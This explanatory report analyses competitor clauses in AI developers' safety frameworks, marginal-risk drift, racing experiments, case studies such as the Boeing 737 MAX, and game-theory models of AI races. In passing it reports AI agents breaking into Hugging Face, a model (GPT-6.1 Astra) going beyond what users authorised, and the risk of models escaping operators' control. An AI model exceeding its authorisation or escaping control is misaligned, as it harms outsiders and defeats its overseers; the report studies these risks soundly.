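Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. In it, the company promised to pause training or hold back models if their abilities outgrew its safeguards. Even that version had an exception for emergencies, such as a rogue state building dangerous AI.

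The October 2024 edition of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy added a footnote about competitors. If another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, because doing so would add little to the overall risk. If it did, it promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk and to press the US government for regulation. OpenAI's four conditions include a public acknowledgement but no promise to seek regulation.

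Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, went further and dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic now commits to delaying development only if it has a significant lead over its competitors and considers the risk of catastrophe significant. It also promised to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts, and to publish regular risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals.

A rival can end Anthropic's commitment to delay more easily than it can trigger OpenAI's clause. OpenAI may lower its requirements only if the rival's model is dangerous and poorly protected. The commitment to delay lapses when Anthropic loses its lead, even if the model that catches up is safe. Suppose that in March Anthropic is six months ahead of everyone else and finds that a new model is too dangerous to develop further. It must delay. If a competitor releases an equally capable model in April, the commitment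 no longer applies, although Anthropic's model is just as dangerous.

Leads of that length may be rare, since the median time at the top of Epoch AI's index is seven weeks. That figure covers only released models, and a company's unreleased models may be further ahead, so Anthropic could have a significant lead that outsiders can't see. Outsiders also can't easily check whether it has lost one.

Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. If one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would no longer be able to do safety research at the frontier. Tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade the public and governments that the danger was real. Some of the strongest safeguards, such as security against the most capable state hackers, might be impossible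 for any company to achieve alone. Finally, Anthropic had hoped its policy would encourage governments to regulate, but political support for regulation had weakened.

Chris Painter, policy director at METR, read an early draft and told Time magazine that replacing firm thresholds could let danger rise gradually, without any single moment setting off an alarm. He was somewhat sympathetic to Anthropic's reasons, and saw the change as a sign that methods for measuring and reducing risk weren't keeping up with the models.

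Unclear tests can also support the opposite conclusion, since a cautious company would assume that a model is past a danger threshold if nobody can tell. Anthropic's argument about rivals is stronger, but any company close behind the leader could make it too, which leads back to the collective action problem. Anthropic's original promise was meant to bind it exactly when caution would put it at a competitive disadvantage.

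### The other developers

Google DeepMind warned in the February 2025 edition of its Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. It argued that some safeguards do little for society unless every relevant developer adopts them, and it presented these safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry. Unlike OpenAI, it didn't promise in that passage to announce a change, keep total risk steady or stay safer than its rivals. DeepMind could also decline to adopt the protocols because a rival had not adopted similar ones, even if that rival had released nothing dangerous.

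Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, also from February 2025, considers a model's marginal risk, meaning how much its dangerous abilities add to the tools and information already available. These include open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A rival's open-weight release can therefore lower the risk that Microsoft attributes to its own model, without any change to Microsoft's rules.

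Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 takes into account what is already available at two points. Meta includes a catastrophic outcome only if it is "net new", meaning that nobody could bring it about in the same way with existing tools. Meta then asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" one of the threats on its list, which a model can't do if a rival's model already gives the same help. OpenAI also lists "net new" among its criteria for deciding which risks to track, but this criterion doesn't directly set the safeguards for a particular model.

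The main limits in xAI's August 2025 Risk Management Framework are fixed numbers, so they don't change when another company releases a model. For example, xAI's models must answer fewer than one in 20 of the restricted questions in its tests, and must lie less than half the time on an honesty benchmark. But a fixed limit can still be weak, since a model that lies 45 percent of the time on that benchmark would pass.

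### Has any developer used its clause?

There is no public record of any developer using a competitor clause. This is fairly good evidence that OpenAI hasn't used its clause, because its conditions require a public acknowledgement. It is weaker evidence about Google DeepMind, which made no such promise, and almost no evidence about Microsoft, whose marginal-risk test would affect an internal assessment that outsiders don't see.

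Developers have loosened their rules by rewriting them. In the same revision that added its competitor clause, OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework and moved it to its usage policies and misuse investigations. Fortune described this as making previously compulsory disinformation tests voluntary. Anthropic had a competitor clause when it dropped its promise to pause, but it changed the policy without invoking the clause. It cited competition as a reason, which makes this the clearest case of rivals' conduct changing a developer's written rules, although no single release prompted the change.

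A clause that lets a developer relax its safety rules when a rival moves first may matter even if nobody uses it. A manager who knows about the clause may put less effort into preparing expensive safeguards, and a rival may expect less criticism for its own shortcuts. There is no direct evidence for either effect.

### How a marginal-risk test drifts

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to the existing level, which includes the risk from other developers' releases. Suppose, using invented figures, that each developer may release a model if it raises the existing risk by no more than 10 percent. If five developers release models in turn and each adds the full 10 percent, the risk rises from 100 to 110, 121, 133, 146 and 161. Each release stays within the limit, but together they raise the risk by 61 percent.

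After *n* releases that each add a share *r*, the level is the starting level times

(1 + r)^n.

At 10 percent, the eighth release more than doubles the original risk. A smaller allowance slows the drift without stopping it:

| Allowed increase per release | Total rise after 5 releases | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 10 percent | 22 percent | 49 percent |
| 5 percent | 28 percent | 63 percent | 165 percent |
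| 10 percent | 61 percent | 159 percent | 573 percent |

At one release every seven weeks, five releases take about eight months. A rule that looks strict for one model can therefore allow a large change within a year or two, even if the developers are careful and honest, because the starting point of the comparison moves with each release.

A fixed starting point would prevent this. If every developer had to keep the total within 10 percent of the original 100, the first release would use up the allowance and the second would fail. OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021 works similarly for one kind of risk, although it measures how much one model helps an attacker and doesn't add up the danger from several companies.

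The illustration assumes that every release adds new danger, which is often wrong for misuse. If a criminal can already download a model that explains how to break into a bank, a second model with the same explanation helps very little. The risk level might go from 100 to 110 with the first release and hardly move afterwards. A marginal-risk test would then correctly pass the later models, and strict safeguards on them would inconvenience honest users without stopping the criminal.

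This reasoning doesn't work for accidents. If A's model can escape its operators' control, an escape by B's model is no less harmful, and the public faces both dangers. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the existence of other companies' models didn't reduce the damage. OpenAI's clause doesn't distinguish between accidents and misuse. Its framework tracks AI self-improvement as well as weapons and cyberattacks, and the self-improvement risk from a rival's model can't easily replace the risk from OpenAI's own.

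### OpenAI's conditions applied to the example

Suppose all five developers had adopted OpenAI's clause, and each used it to lower its safeguards after the previous release. The requirement to confirm that the risk has changed wouldn't stop them. The first release raised the risk from 100 to 110, so the second developer could truthfully confirm the increase, and its own release would give the third developer the evidence it needed.

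The requirement to acknowledge each change publicly would let outsiders track the total drift. This is useful because drift is hardest to notice when no one can see the individual steps, but the requirement doesn't limit how far the drift can go.

The limit on overall risk could stop the drift, depending on how developers interpret it. OpenAI hasn't said what level to compare the risk with or how large an increase counts as meaningful. If each developer compares the risk just before and just after its own adjustment, and treats a 10 percent increase as minor, all five stay within the limit. If they compare it with the level before anyone loosened anything, the second developer would bring the total increase to 21 percent and might have to stop.

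The promise to stay more protective than the rival prevents safeguards from getting weaker at each step, because each developer has to do better than the one it responds to. But safeguards better than the rival's don't guarantee less harm. Suppose the rival's model gets 1,000 dangerous requests a month and blocks 60 percent, so 400 get through. OpenAI's more popular model gets 5,000. If OpenAI lowered its blocking rate from 99 to 70 percent, it would still be more protective than the rival, but the requests it let through would rise from 50 to 1,500. The limit on overall risk should rule out this change, since the two companies' total would rise from 450 to 1,900, but the conditions work much less well against many small steps than against one large one.

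OpenAI also doesn't commit to restoring the old requirements if the rival improves its safeguards. Its general commitment to reassess safeguards when new evidence emerges might lead to the same result. Without a firmer rule, a rival's lapse of a few months could lower OpenAI's standard for much longer.

### The case for competitor clauses

The main defence of these rules is that a developer that holds back alone may give up its influence without making anyone safer. Its customers would move to a less careful company, and it would have less money for safety research and less say when governments write rules. It is disputed whether one company's restraint has so little effect on the others, but if it does, a rule that makes the careful company fall behind would do harm. OpenAI's conditions fit this argument fairly well, because they allow weaker safeguards only where the stronger ones would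 have prevented little. Anthropic's condition fits it less well, because a rival can end Anthropic's lead with a safe model.

A published clause is also more open than a silent change. Without one, a company under pressure could interpret a threshold generously, run fewer tests or accept a weaker safeguard, and outsiders might never find out. OpenAI has told the public in advance what would make it loosen its rules, and has promised to announce any loosening. If it broke that promise, journalists and employees could point to a definite public commitment. This defence doesn't cover a clause like Google DeepMind's, which came without a promise to announce anything.

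Conditional promises may also last longer than absolute ones. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause after about two and a half years, before the promise had led to a long halt. A weaker rule that a company follows under pressure could protect the public more than a strict rule that it rewrites. But a rule with many exceptions is easy to follow, so a company shows little by keeping it.

Developers with such clauses could reduce the need for them by supporting a common rule, either a limit on speed or a safety requirement, that binds every developer. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for laboratories to control the pace of frontier development together, with government measures that change their incentives. If every developer had to keep comparable safeguards, a rival could trigger OpenAI's clause only by breaking the common rule. Until then, OpenAI could limit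 the gradual rise in risk by measuring overall risk from a fixed date, counting its earlier adjustments towards the total, and letting an outside evaluator check the result. These changes would still allow it to respond to a reckless rival.

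## What do experiments and races in other fields show?

Outsiders can rarely tell from an AI launch what the developer would have done without its rival. Experiments let researchers set the rules of the race, and older industries offer longer records and better measures of quality. Both kinds of evidence are indirect, because none of the people studied were building AI.

### A race between two imaginary companies

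For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited people online and paired them at random. Each player ran an imaginary company in a race for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved their company forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. They then saw each other's choice.

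Unsafe also paid more in each round. Players earned 1 point each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race ran for at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who had taken more steps by the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

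Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything that player had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player chose Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. For example, a winner in the 60 percent group who chose Unsafe in a third of the rounds had a 20 percent chance of losing everything.

Even in the 90 percent group, a player had good reason to choose Unsafe at least once. In a nine-round race, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 points each (9 plus half the prize). If one of them chooses Unsafe in a single round, she wins outright. She then has 110.4 points and a 10 percent risk of losing them to a setback, so her expected score is about 99.

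Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their main predictions before collecting the data. They expected players to choose Safe more often at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent. They also expected a player's general taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict Unsafe choices. The data supported neither prediction. Players chose Unsafe in about 56 percent of decisions at each risk level.

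The researchers added the 10 percent group after the first results differed from their model's predictions. Players in that group chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time, which suggests that people respond to risk when the difference is large enough. But about 69 percent of the 10 percent group came from South Africa, compared with 23 percent of the 60 percent group. In regressions that control for nationality, age and sex, the difference between the groups' choices is too small to distinguish from chance.

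### Copying the rival's last move

The main finding was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. It came from an exploratory analysis, a search for patterns the researchers had not predicted, of 2,888 decisions by 338 players from the second round onwards. In the fullest model, the coefficient is 0.607, so the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high (e^0.607) after an Unsafe move by the opponent as after a Safe one. A player with a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe after a Safe move would have about a 65 percent chance after an Unsafe one. This estimate applies to players who had just chosen Safe themselves and were in an average position in the race.

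The size of the effect depends on the statistical model. A simpler model gives a coefficient of 0.832, or odds about 2.3 times as high. The preregistered model, which allows for some pairs choosing Unsafe more often than others throughout, gives 0.282, or odds about 1.3 times as high, and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057). Because the pairing was random, the link probably means that some players responded to their opponents. But a player who favours Unsafe may provoke her opponent into choosing it and then carry on as before, which makes her look more responsive than she is. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading the coefficients as the causal effect of one move on the next.

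The evidence that falling behind leads to Unsafe choices is weaker, although the paper's title emphasises it. In the fullest model, each step of a player's lead lowers the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but this estimate applies only when both players have just chosen Safe. When a player has just chosen Unsafe, a lead goes with slightly more Unsafe play, if anything. In the simpler model, position has no clear effect.

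The rules could also explain some of the effect. A player who lost the race couldn't suffer a setback, so someone far behind could choose Unsafe with almost no risk. But a trailing AI developer's model can still cause an accident if the developer comes second.

Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated populations of players who imitate more successful strategies. When imitation strongly favoured higher payoffs, always choosing Unsafe did best at the 10 percent maximum. At 60 and 90 percent, the best strategy was to copy the opponent's last move, after opening with Unsafe at 60 percent and Safe at 90 percent. The researchers chose these strategies after seeing how people had played, so the simulation helps to explain the results but doesn't test them independently.

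A more basic limit of the experiment is that every player had a rival. Without a comparison group that developed technology alone, it can't show that competition makes people less careful, only how people behave once they are competing. The setback also hurt only the player who took the risk. Players might have been more careful if their choices had endangered strangers, or less careful if strangers had borne all the harm. Finally, the players were individuals playing for a few pounds, with no customers, regulators or safety staff.

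The experiment is most useful as evidence on whether B becomes more willing to cut corners after seeing A do so, which is one step in the argument for induced risk. But players saw every move their opponents made, while developers often can't see how carefully a rival has tested its model. Developers may therefore respond less to a rival's shortcuts, or respond to shortcuts the rival never took.

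### Biologists racing to publish

*Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studies real races among structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. The first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit. A team that spends longer gets a better structure but runs a greater risk that another team will publish first.

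The archive scores each structure on how well it fits the experimental data, which gave the researchers an objective measure of quality. They identified races by finding teams that worked on identical proteins at the same time. They also estimated each project's potential by predicting how often other scientists would cite the result, based on facts known before the project started, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it.

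Hill and Stein found that projects at the 90th percentile of potential were 4 percentage points, or 60 percent, more likely to be part of a race than projects at the 10th. Teams finished the high-potential projects more than two months sooner, and the resulting structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. If quality scores follow a bell curve, a drop of that size would move an average structure to about the bottom quarter.

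Hill and Stein tested whether important proteins score lower only because they are harder to solve. Adjusting for difficulty hardly changed the estimates. They also looked at structural-genomics groups, which receive US government funding to map a wide variety of proteins and care less about publishing first. Only about 20 percent of these groups' structures ever appear in a journal, compared with more than 80 percent of other teams'. Quality fell less steeply with potential in these groups than in other teams. This points to competition, because difficulty alone should have made quality fall equally steeply in both.

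They also ran a survey experiment on researchers in several fields, randomly varying how competitive a project appeared to be. Researchers who believed a project was very competitive worked faster and did fewer quality checks. This is the most direct evidence in these studies that competition itself makes people check less. It also supports the idea that a firm may hurry before its rival does anything, since these researchers reacted to the threat of losing rather than to another team's publication.

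Later teams usually corrected the errors by solving the same protein again, which typically cost about $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeat work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since the archive opened in 1971.

### Boeing's answer to a new Airbus

In December 2010, Airbus launched the A320neo, an existing aircraft with new engines meant to improve fuel efficiency by up to 15 percent. The following month, James Albaugh, who ran Boeing's commercial aircraft business, told employees that he didn't expect Boeing to put new engines on its own 737. He thought the better choice was probably a completely new small aircraft towards the end of the decade.

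Boeing changed its mind within months. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), citing a New York Times story, the head of American Airlines called Boeing's chief executive that spring to say he was about to buy hundreds of aircraft from Airbus. American had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade. In July it ordered 260 Airbus aircraft and pledged to buy 100 re-engined 737s, and in August Boeing launched the 737 MAX. A market analyst estimated that new engines would cost about $3 billion and a new design roughly $10 billion.

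The larger engines made the aircraft less stable in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically based on readings from a single sensor. Boeing assumed that pilots would cope with a malfunction, although most didn't know the software existed. Faulty readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

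The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report and named pressure to compete with the A320neo as one of five themes in their findings. They concluded that efforts to cut costs and keep to schedule had endangered passengers in several instances. A leading principle of Boeing's programme was that pilots wouldn't need simulator training, and Boeing abandoned it only in January 2020, after both crashes.

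The case for induced risk is stronger here than in any AI launch on record, because Albaugh's statements show what Boeing intended before its customer turned to Airbus. But this evidence explains only why Boeing re-engined the 737, not why it made MCAS rely on one sensor. Boeing could have re-engined the aircraft and still had MCAS use both sensors, as it decided to do after the crashes. It also didn't obviously lack time, since the regulator certified the MAX more than five years after the launch.

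The staff also blamed Boeing's culture after its 1997 merger with McDonnell Douglas, and weak oversight by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which let Boeing employees check some of the work on its behalf. Investigators had found similar failures with Boeing's 787 after battery fires in 2013. Boeing didn't build the 787 in response to the A320neo, so the A320neo's launch can't explain those failures. Flying became much safer in the two decades before the crashes, while Boeing and Airbus were competing. The MAX shows that a rival's product can lead to decisions that end in disaster, but not how often this happens.

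### Hospitals that competed on quality

Hospital competition in England had the opposite effect. From January 2006, National Health Service doctors had to offer patients a choice of five hospitals. The government also fixed the price of almost every procedure, which local purchasing bodies had previously negotiated with hospitals. Patients could compare waiting times when they booked, and a website launched in 2007 listed death and infection rates.

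*Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2011) compared how outcomes changed after the reform in places with many competing hospitals and in places with few, using data on about 160 hospitals. Death rates after heart attacks were higher in the more competitive places before the reform and lower there afterwards. Deaths from all causes followed the same pattern. Patients in the more competitive places also went home sooner, and their treatment cost no more.

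When prices are fixed, hospitals compete on quality because they can't attract patients by charging less. If the price is higher than the cost of treating one more patient, a hospital gains from every patient it attracts, so it spends more on quality until the extra profit runs out. When hospitals can also compete on price, there is no general theoretical prediction about quality, and Gaynor and colleagues cite some studies in which competition raised quality and others in which it lowered quality. An earlier English reform, in the 1990s, let hospitals compete for contracts on both price and quality, but buyers had very little information about quality.

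Most studies of American hospitals paid at fixed prices also find that competition improves care, but one study of Los Angeles found higher death rates among heart attack and pneumonia patients where hospitals faced more competition. The English reform introduced choice and fixed prices together, so its results don't separate the effects of the two.

### What separates the cases

The cases differ in what buyers could see, how prices were set, and who suffered when quality fell.

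| Case | Could buyers see quality? | Was the price fixed? | Who bore the harm? | Effect of competition on quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structures | Yes, through public scores | No price, but a reward for being first | Later researchers, who repeated the work | Lowered it |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Airlines could see fuel costs but not the fault in MCAS | No | Passengers and crew, then Boeing | Probably lowered it |
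| English hospitals after 2006 | Partly, through waiting times and death rates | Yes | Patients | Raised it |

Competition can lower quality even when people can check it. Anyone could look up the score of a protein structure, yet scientists produced worse structures when they were racing, because they got most of their credit for finishing first. A hospital, by contrast, gains nothing from being the first to offer a hip operation. Competition seems to raise quality when customers can judge it and the supplier earns more by improving it, and to lower quality when speed or cost matters more.

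Making people bear the harm from the risks they take is also not enough to deter them. In Fernández Domingos and Han's race, the winner could lose everything, and players still chose Unsafe more than half the time because the prize was large. Boeing's mistakes had cost it nearly $19 billion by January 2020, but those costs came years after the decisions that led to them, while the loss of American's order was immediate.

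The 737 MAX case was especially dangerous because airlines were choosing between aircraft partly on running costs, the flaw was hidden, and most of the people it could kill had no say in the purchase. English patients, by contrast, were choosing hospitals for their own treatment.

### Which conditions AI releases meet

AI customers can judge everyday quality much better than severe risks. Safety reports could help them judge those risks, but developers sometimes publish the reports late. On severe risks, AI customers are therefore more like the airlines with MCAS than like the English patients.

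Speed matters more in AI than in hospital care, but probably less than in structural biology. Leads in AI typically last only weeks, so a developer that delays by two months can lose its place at the top. But a model that comes second can still earn a great deal of money, whereas the second team to solve a protein structure may get little credit.

No regulator fixes the price of AI models. A developer that pays for extra monitoring has to charge more or earn less than a rival that skips it. Fixing prices would remove the temptation to undercut rivals, but developers would then compete on whatever customers notice, such as a model's programming ability, not on protection against rare disasters.

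Many victims of a severe accident or attack would be outsiders, as Hugging Face was. AI releases therefore meet the conditions for useful competition fairly well when it comes to everyday faults, but poorly when it comes to the severe harms that safety frameworks are mainly meant to prevent.

Better everyday quality could still reduce some severe risks. People having heart attacks rarely choose their hospital, so the English hospitals probably cut those deaths by improving care in general while competing for other patients. A similar spillover is possible in AI. A model that goes beyond what users have authorised, as GPT-6.1 Astra did, would annoy customers and could also cause a serious accident. Spillovers are less likely for safeguards that customers don't benefit from, such as filters against requests for help with weapons.

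Regulation could create the conditions that a market lacks, as the government did when it set hospital prices and published death rates. But the FAA had far more power over Boeing than any regulator has over AI developers, and it still approved the 737 MAX after letting Boeing's own staff do some of the checks.

The risk also depends on whether mistakes can be corrected. Biologists could solve a protein's structure again, and the FAA could ground the MAX, though it did so only after 346 people had died. An AI developer can withdraw a faulty model that runs on its own computers, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

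## When does competition make firms less careful, according to game theory?

Biologists racing to publish produced worse protein structures, while English hospitals improved once patients could choose between them. Game theory can help explain why the effects of competition differ. A model specifies each firm's options and what it stands to gain from them. Researchers then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no firm would gain by changing its own choice alone. If firms take more risk in equilibrium than they would have agreed on together, competition has made them less careful.

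### Teams that trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the oldest of the main game-theory models of AI competition. In it, n teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, so the risk of disaster depends only on the winner's precautions.

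A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that all of them have chosen the same s. One team considers lowering its safety by a tiny amount, ε. This raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to the team and losing is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is s·e and the expected gain is s·e·ε/μ. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case its AI is now more likely to fail, which costs ε/n. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

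s = μ/(e·n), or 1 if this is more than 1.

The chance of disaster is 1 − s. With μ = 1 and enmity e = 1, it is 50 percent for two teams and 80 percent for five. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams take full precautions, and the risk for five teams falls to 60 percent.

Teams take less care when there are more of them, because each is less likely to win and its low safety harms it only if it wins. Adding teams doesn't change how much a small cut in safety improves a team's chance of winning. A higher μ makes every team safer, because cutting corners rarely changes the winner when capabilities differ widely. Armstrong and his co-authors therefore suggest steering research towards approaches in which risk-taking brings little advantage.

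### What the teams know about each other

Knowing more about capabilities can make the race more dangerous. If each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rivals', more capable teams are more careful. The equilibrium safety level is x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1.

If every team knows every other team's capability, the strongest team wins, but its lead over the second team, Δ, limits how safe it can be. If the leader's safety level is s, the second team can overtake it only by setting its own safety level below s − Δ. The second team's expected payoff would then be about s − Δ, compared with s(1 − e) if it let the leader win. It gains nothing by overtaking as long as s is no higher than Δ/e, so the leader sets its safety level at Δ/e.

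With μ = 2, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 percent | 33 percent | 42 percent |
| 5 | 1 | 60 percent | 67 percent | 67 percent |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 percent | 19 percent | 23 percent |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20 percent | 44 percent | 45 percent |

In this model, the risk is always lowest when teams know no one's capability, not even their own. Whether it is higher when teams know every team's capability or only their own depends on the other parameters. With two teams, e = 0.5 and μ = 0.5, the risk is 67 percent if all capabilities are public and 78 percent if each team knows only its own.

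In some races, private information also makes extra teams lower the risk of disaster instead of raising it. When e = 0.5 and μ = 6, the chance of disaster is 2.1 percent with two teams and about 0.5 percent with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

These results suggest that, besides taking a rival's customers or trust, a release can make the rival less careful by showing how capable the release's maker is. Suppose a leader with e = 1 believes it is 0.6 ahead and sets its safety at 0.6. A competitor's launch then shows that the lead is only 0.2. By the formula Δ/e, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and its chance of causing a disaster doubles from 40 to 80 percent, although it hasn't lost any sales. A disappointing launch would make the leader more careful, because it would show that the lead is larger than the leader believed.

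A commenter in *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion, objects that the model has each team choose a safety level once and keep it. A real developer might become much more careful if its managers came to believe their current work was dangerous, so learning about its own progress could lower the risk. OpenAI did tighten its safeguards in August 2026 after the Hugging Face break-in and the evidence about Astra's abilities. The objection doesn't apply when a team cuts safety because it learns that a rival is close.

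### Two firms deciding when to release

Armstrong's teams cannot test their systems or withdraw them. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) gives firms both options. Two firms each have a finished AI system and choose whether to release it now, in period 1, or wait until period 2. Each system is unsafe with probability λ. A safe system that has the market to itself earns 1 per period. An unsafe one causes a catastrophe as soon as the firm releases it. The firm then pays L in liability, while society as a whole suffers harm D, which may be much larger.

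A firm that releases in period 1 finds out whether its system is safe and withdraws it if it isn't. If a firm waits, it tests its system privately. The test detects an unsafe system with probability β and never flags a safe one.

If both firms release at the same time, they share sales and liability equally. If only one releases early and its system proves safe, it keeps a share k > 1/2 of the market after the other arrives. This is the first-mover advantage. A number ρ measures how similar the two systems are. At ρ = 0 their risks are independent, and at ρ = 1 the systems are either both safe or both unsafe.

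Take the case in which tests are perfect (β = 1), both periods count equally and L = 1. If λ = 0.55, an early release brings an expected 0.45 in sales and 0.55 in liability, a loss of 0.10. Early release teaches nothing that a test wouldn't, so the firms would earn most together if both waited. But a firm that goes first also gains

(chance that both systems are safe) × (k − 1/2).

The head start matters only if both systems are safe, because otherwise the firms don't compete in period 2. With k = 0.8 and independent risks, the chance that both are safe is 0.45², or about 0.20, and the gain is about 0.06. The expected profits over both periods are:

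| | Rival waits | Rival releases early |
|---|---|---|
| Firm waits | 0.349 | 0.288 |
| Firm releases early | 0.310 | 0.299 |

Each firm does best by matching its rival, whether the rival waits or releases early. Both waiting is therefore an equilibrium, and so is both releasing early, although each firm earns about 14 percent less in the second. Choi and colleagues call the second equilibrium a race to the bottom driven by fear of missing out. It exists because two firms that release together split the loss of 0.10, so each bears 0.05, which is less than the 0.06 it would give up by letting the other go first.

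This model is closer to the idea of induced risk than most, since a firm that would otherwise have waited releases early only because its rival does. A rumour could also be enough to cause early releases. If each firm expects the other to release early, both will, because releasing early is then in each firm's own interest.

Small changes in the market remove the problem or make it worse. If k is 0.7 instead of 0.8, the gain from going first falls to about 0.04 and both firms wait. If k stays at 0.8 but the systems are very similar (ρ = 0.8), the chance that both are safe doubles to 0.40. The gain from going first then rises to 0.12, more than the whole loss of 0.10, so each firm releases early whatever the other does. Similarity makes the race worse because a firm whose own system is safe can expect its competitor's system to be safe too.

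Liability can't fully solve this. Choi and colleagues show that a single firm has the same reasons to release or wait as society does if its liability is L = D/(1 + C), where D is the cost of a catastrophe to society and C is the benefit to consumers from a safe system. If consumers gain as much as the firm does (C = 1) and D is 10, liability should be 5. Two competing firms facing this liability can still release too early, because each counts the sales it takes from the other as a gain. Choi and colleagues suggest reducing first-mover advantages and making systems less similar. They also see a case for direct regulation, since governments have few ways to do either.

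### Waiting for the rival to go first

The same model can produce too much waiting. Suppose the two systems have identical risk (ρ = 1), so one firm's release shows exactly whether the other's system is safe. Suppose also that the private test catches only three quarters of unsafe systems, and that λ and k are both 0.6. If neither firm releases early, each expects to earn about 0.07. If one does, it expects to earn 0.04, while the other expects 0.16 because it enters only after seeing that the system is safe. An early release would raise their combined earnings from about 0.14 to 0.20, but both firms wait because the one that released first would earn less than if both had waited.

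In this case A's release could make B more careful, because B can wait and learn from what happens. But if B's own tests are more informative than A's experience, B learns little from A, and an early release by A gives B more reason to hurry. Better testing therefore doesn't steadily reduce the danger of a race. It makes waiting more valuable to the two firms together, but it also removes B's reason to let A go first.

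Choi and colleagues find that the outcome changes as systems become riskier. With L = 1 and equal weight on both periods, a race to the bottom can occur at λ = 0.6 if the first mover keeps more than 75 percent of the market. If it keeps less, the typical problem is too little early release. Above λ of about 0.73, neither firm releases early, which is also what they would choose if they decided together. These results exclude races caused by fear of missing out, which can occur in either of the first two situations.

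"Too little" here means less than would maximize the firms' joint profits. When the harm to society is very large, the public is usually best off if no firm releases early, so the firms' reluctance to go first may be a good thing.

The model assumes that an unsafe system is discovered within one period and that its maker can then withdraw it, so it doesn't cover open-weight models. An AI system may also run for months without trouble and still have a dangerous fault, so A's uneventful launch could make B too confident. The equal split of liability is another strong assumption, because it means that two unsafe systems released together cause no more total damage than one. This assumption, like the marginal-risk tests in some safety frameworks, fits misuse better than accidents.

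### More firms, or more computing power

Choi and colleagues model only two firms, so their results don't show what a third would do. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) compare markets with different numbers of firms in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. In their model, firms compete to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of arriving first, and safety, which lowers the chance of "doom" but delays arrival. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry puts more into speed and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives.

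In the model, a firm expects to gain from reaching AGI only if the market is below a critical size. Above that size, the race is so dangerous that reaching AGI has a negative expected value, but firms race anyway. Dziuda's explanation, in an article by the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026), is that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

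Suppose, as an illustration, that safe AGI is worth 10 to the firm that builds it, that a catastrophe means a loss of 30 for every firm, and that the first AGI has a 50 percent chance of causing one. The first firm to build AGI then expects a payoff of 5 − 15 = −10. But a firm that stays out while others race still expects to lose 15. Joining as one of five equal competitors gives it a one in five chance at the expected gain of 5, which reduces its expected loss to 14. Every firm therefore has reason to race, although all would be better off if nobody did.

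Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on risk depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. According to the UChicago Harris article, additional resources can make development safer when there are few firms, because the firms put part of them into safety. A cap on computing power could then increase the risk. In a crowded market, extra resources increase the risk, and a cap would reduce it. Dziuda suggested limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

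This result complicates a common policy proposal, but a regulator can't tell whether the present market is above or below the critical size, because that size depends on the value of winning and the chance of doom, which no one can measure.

### The racing hurdle

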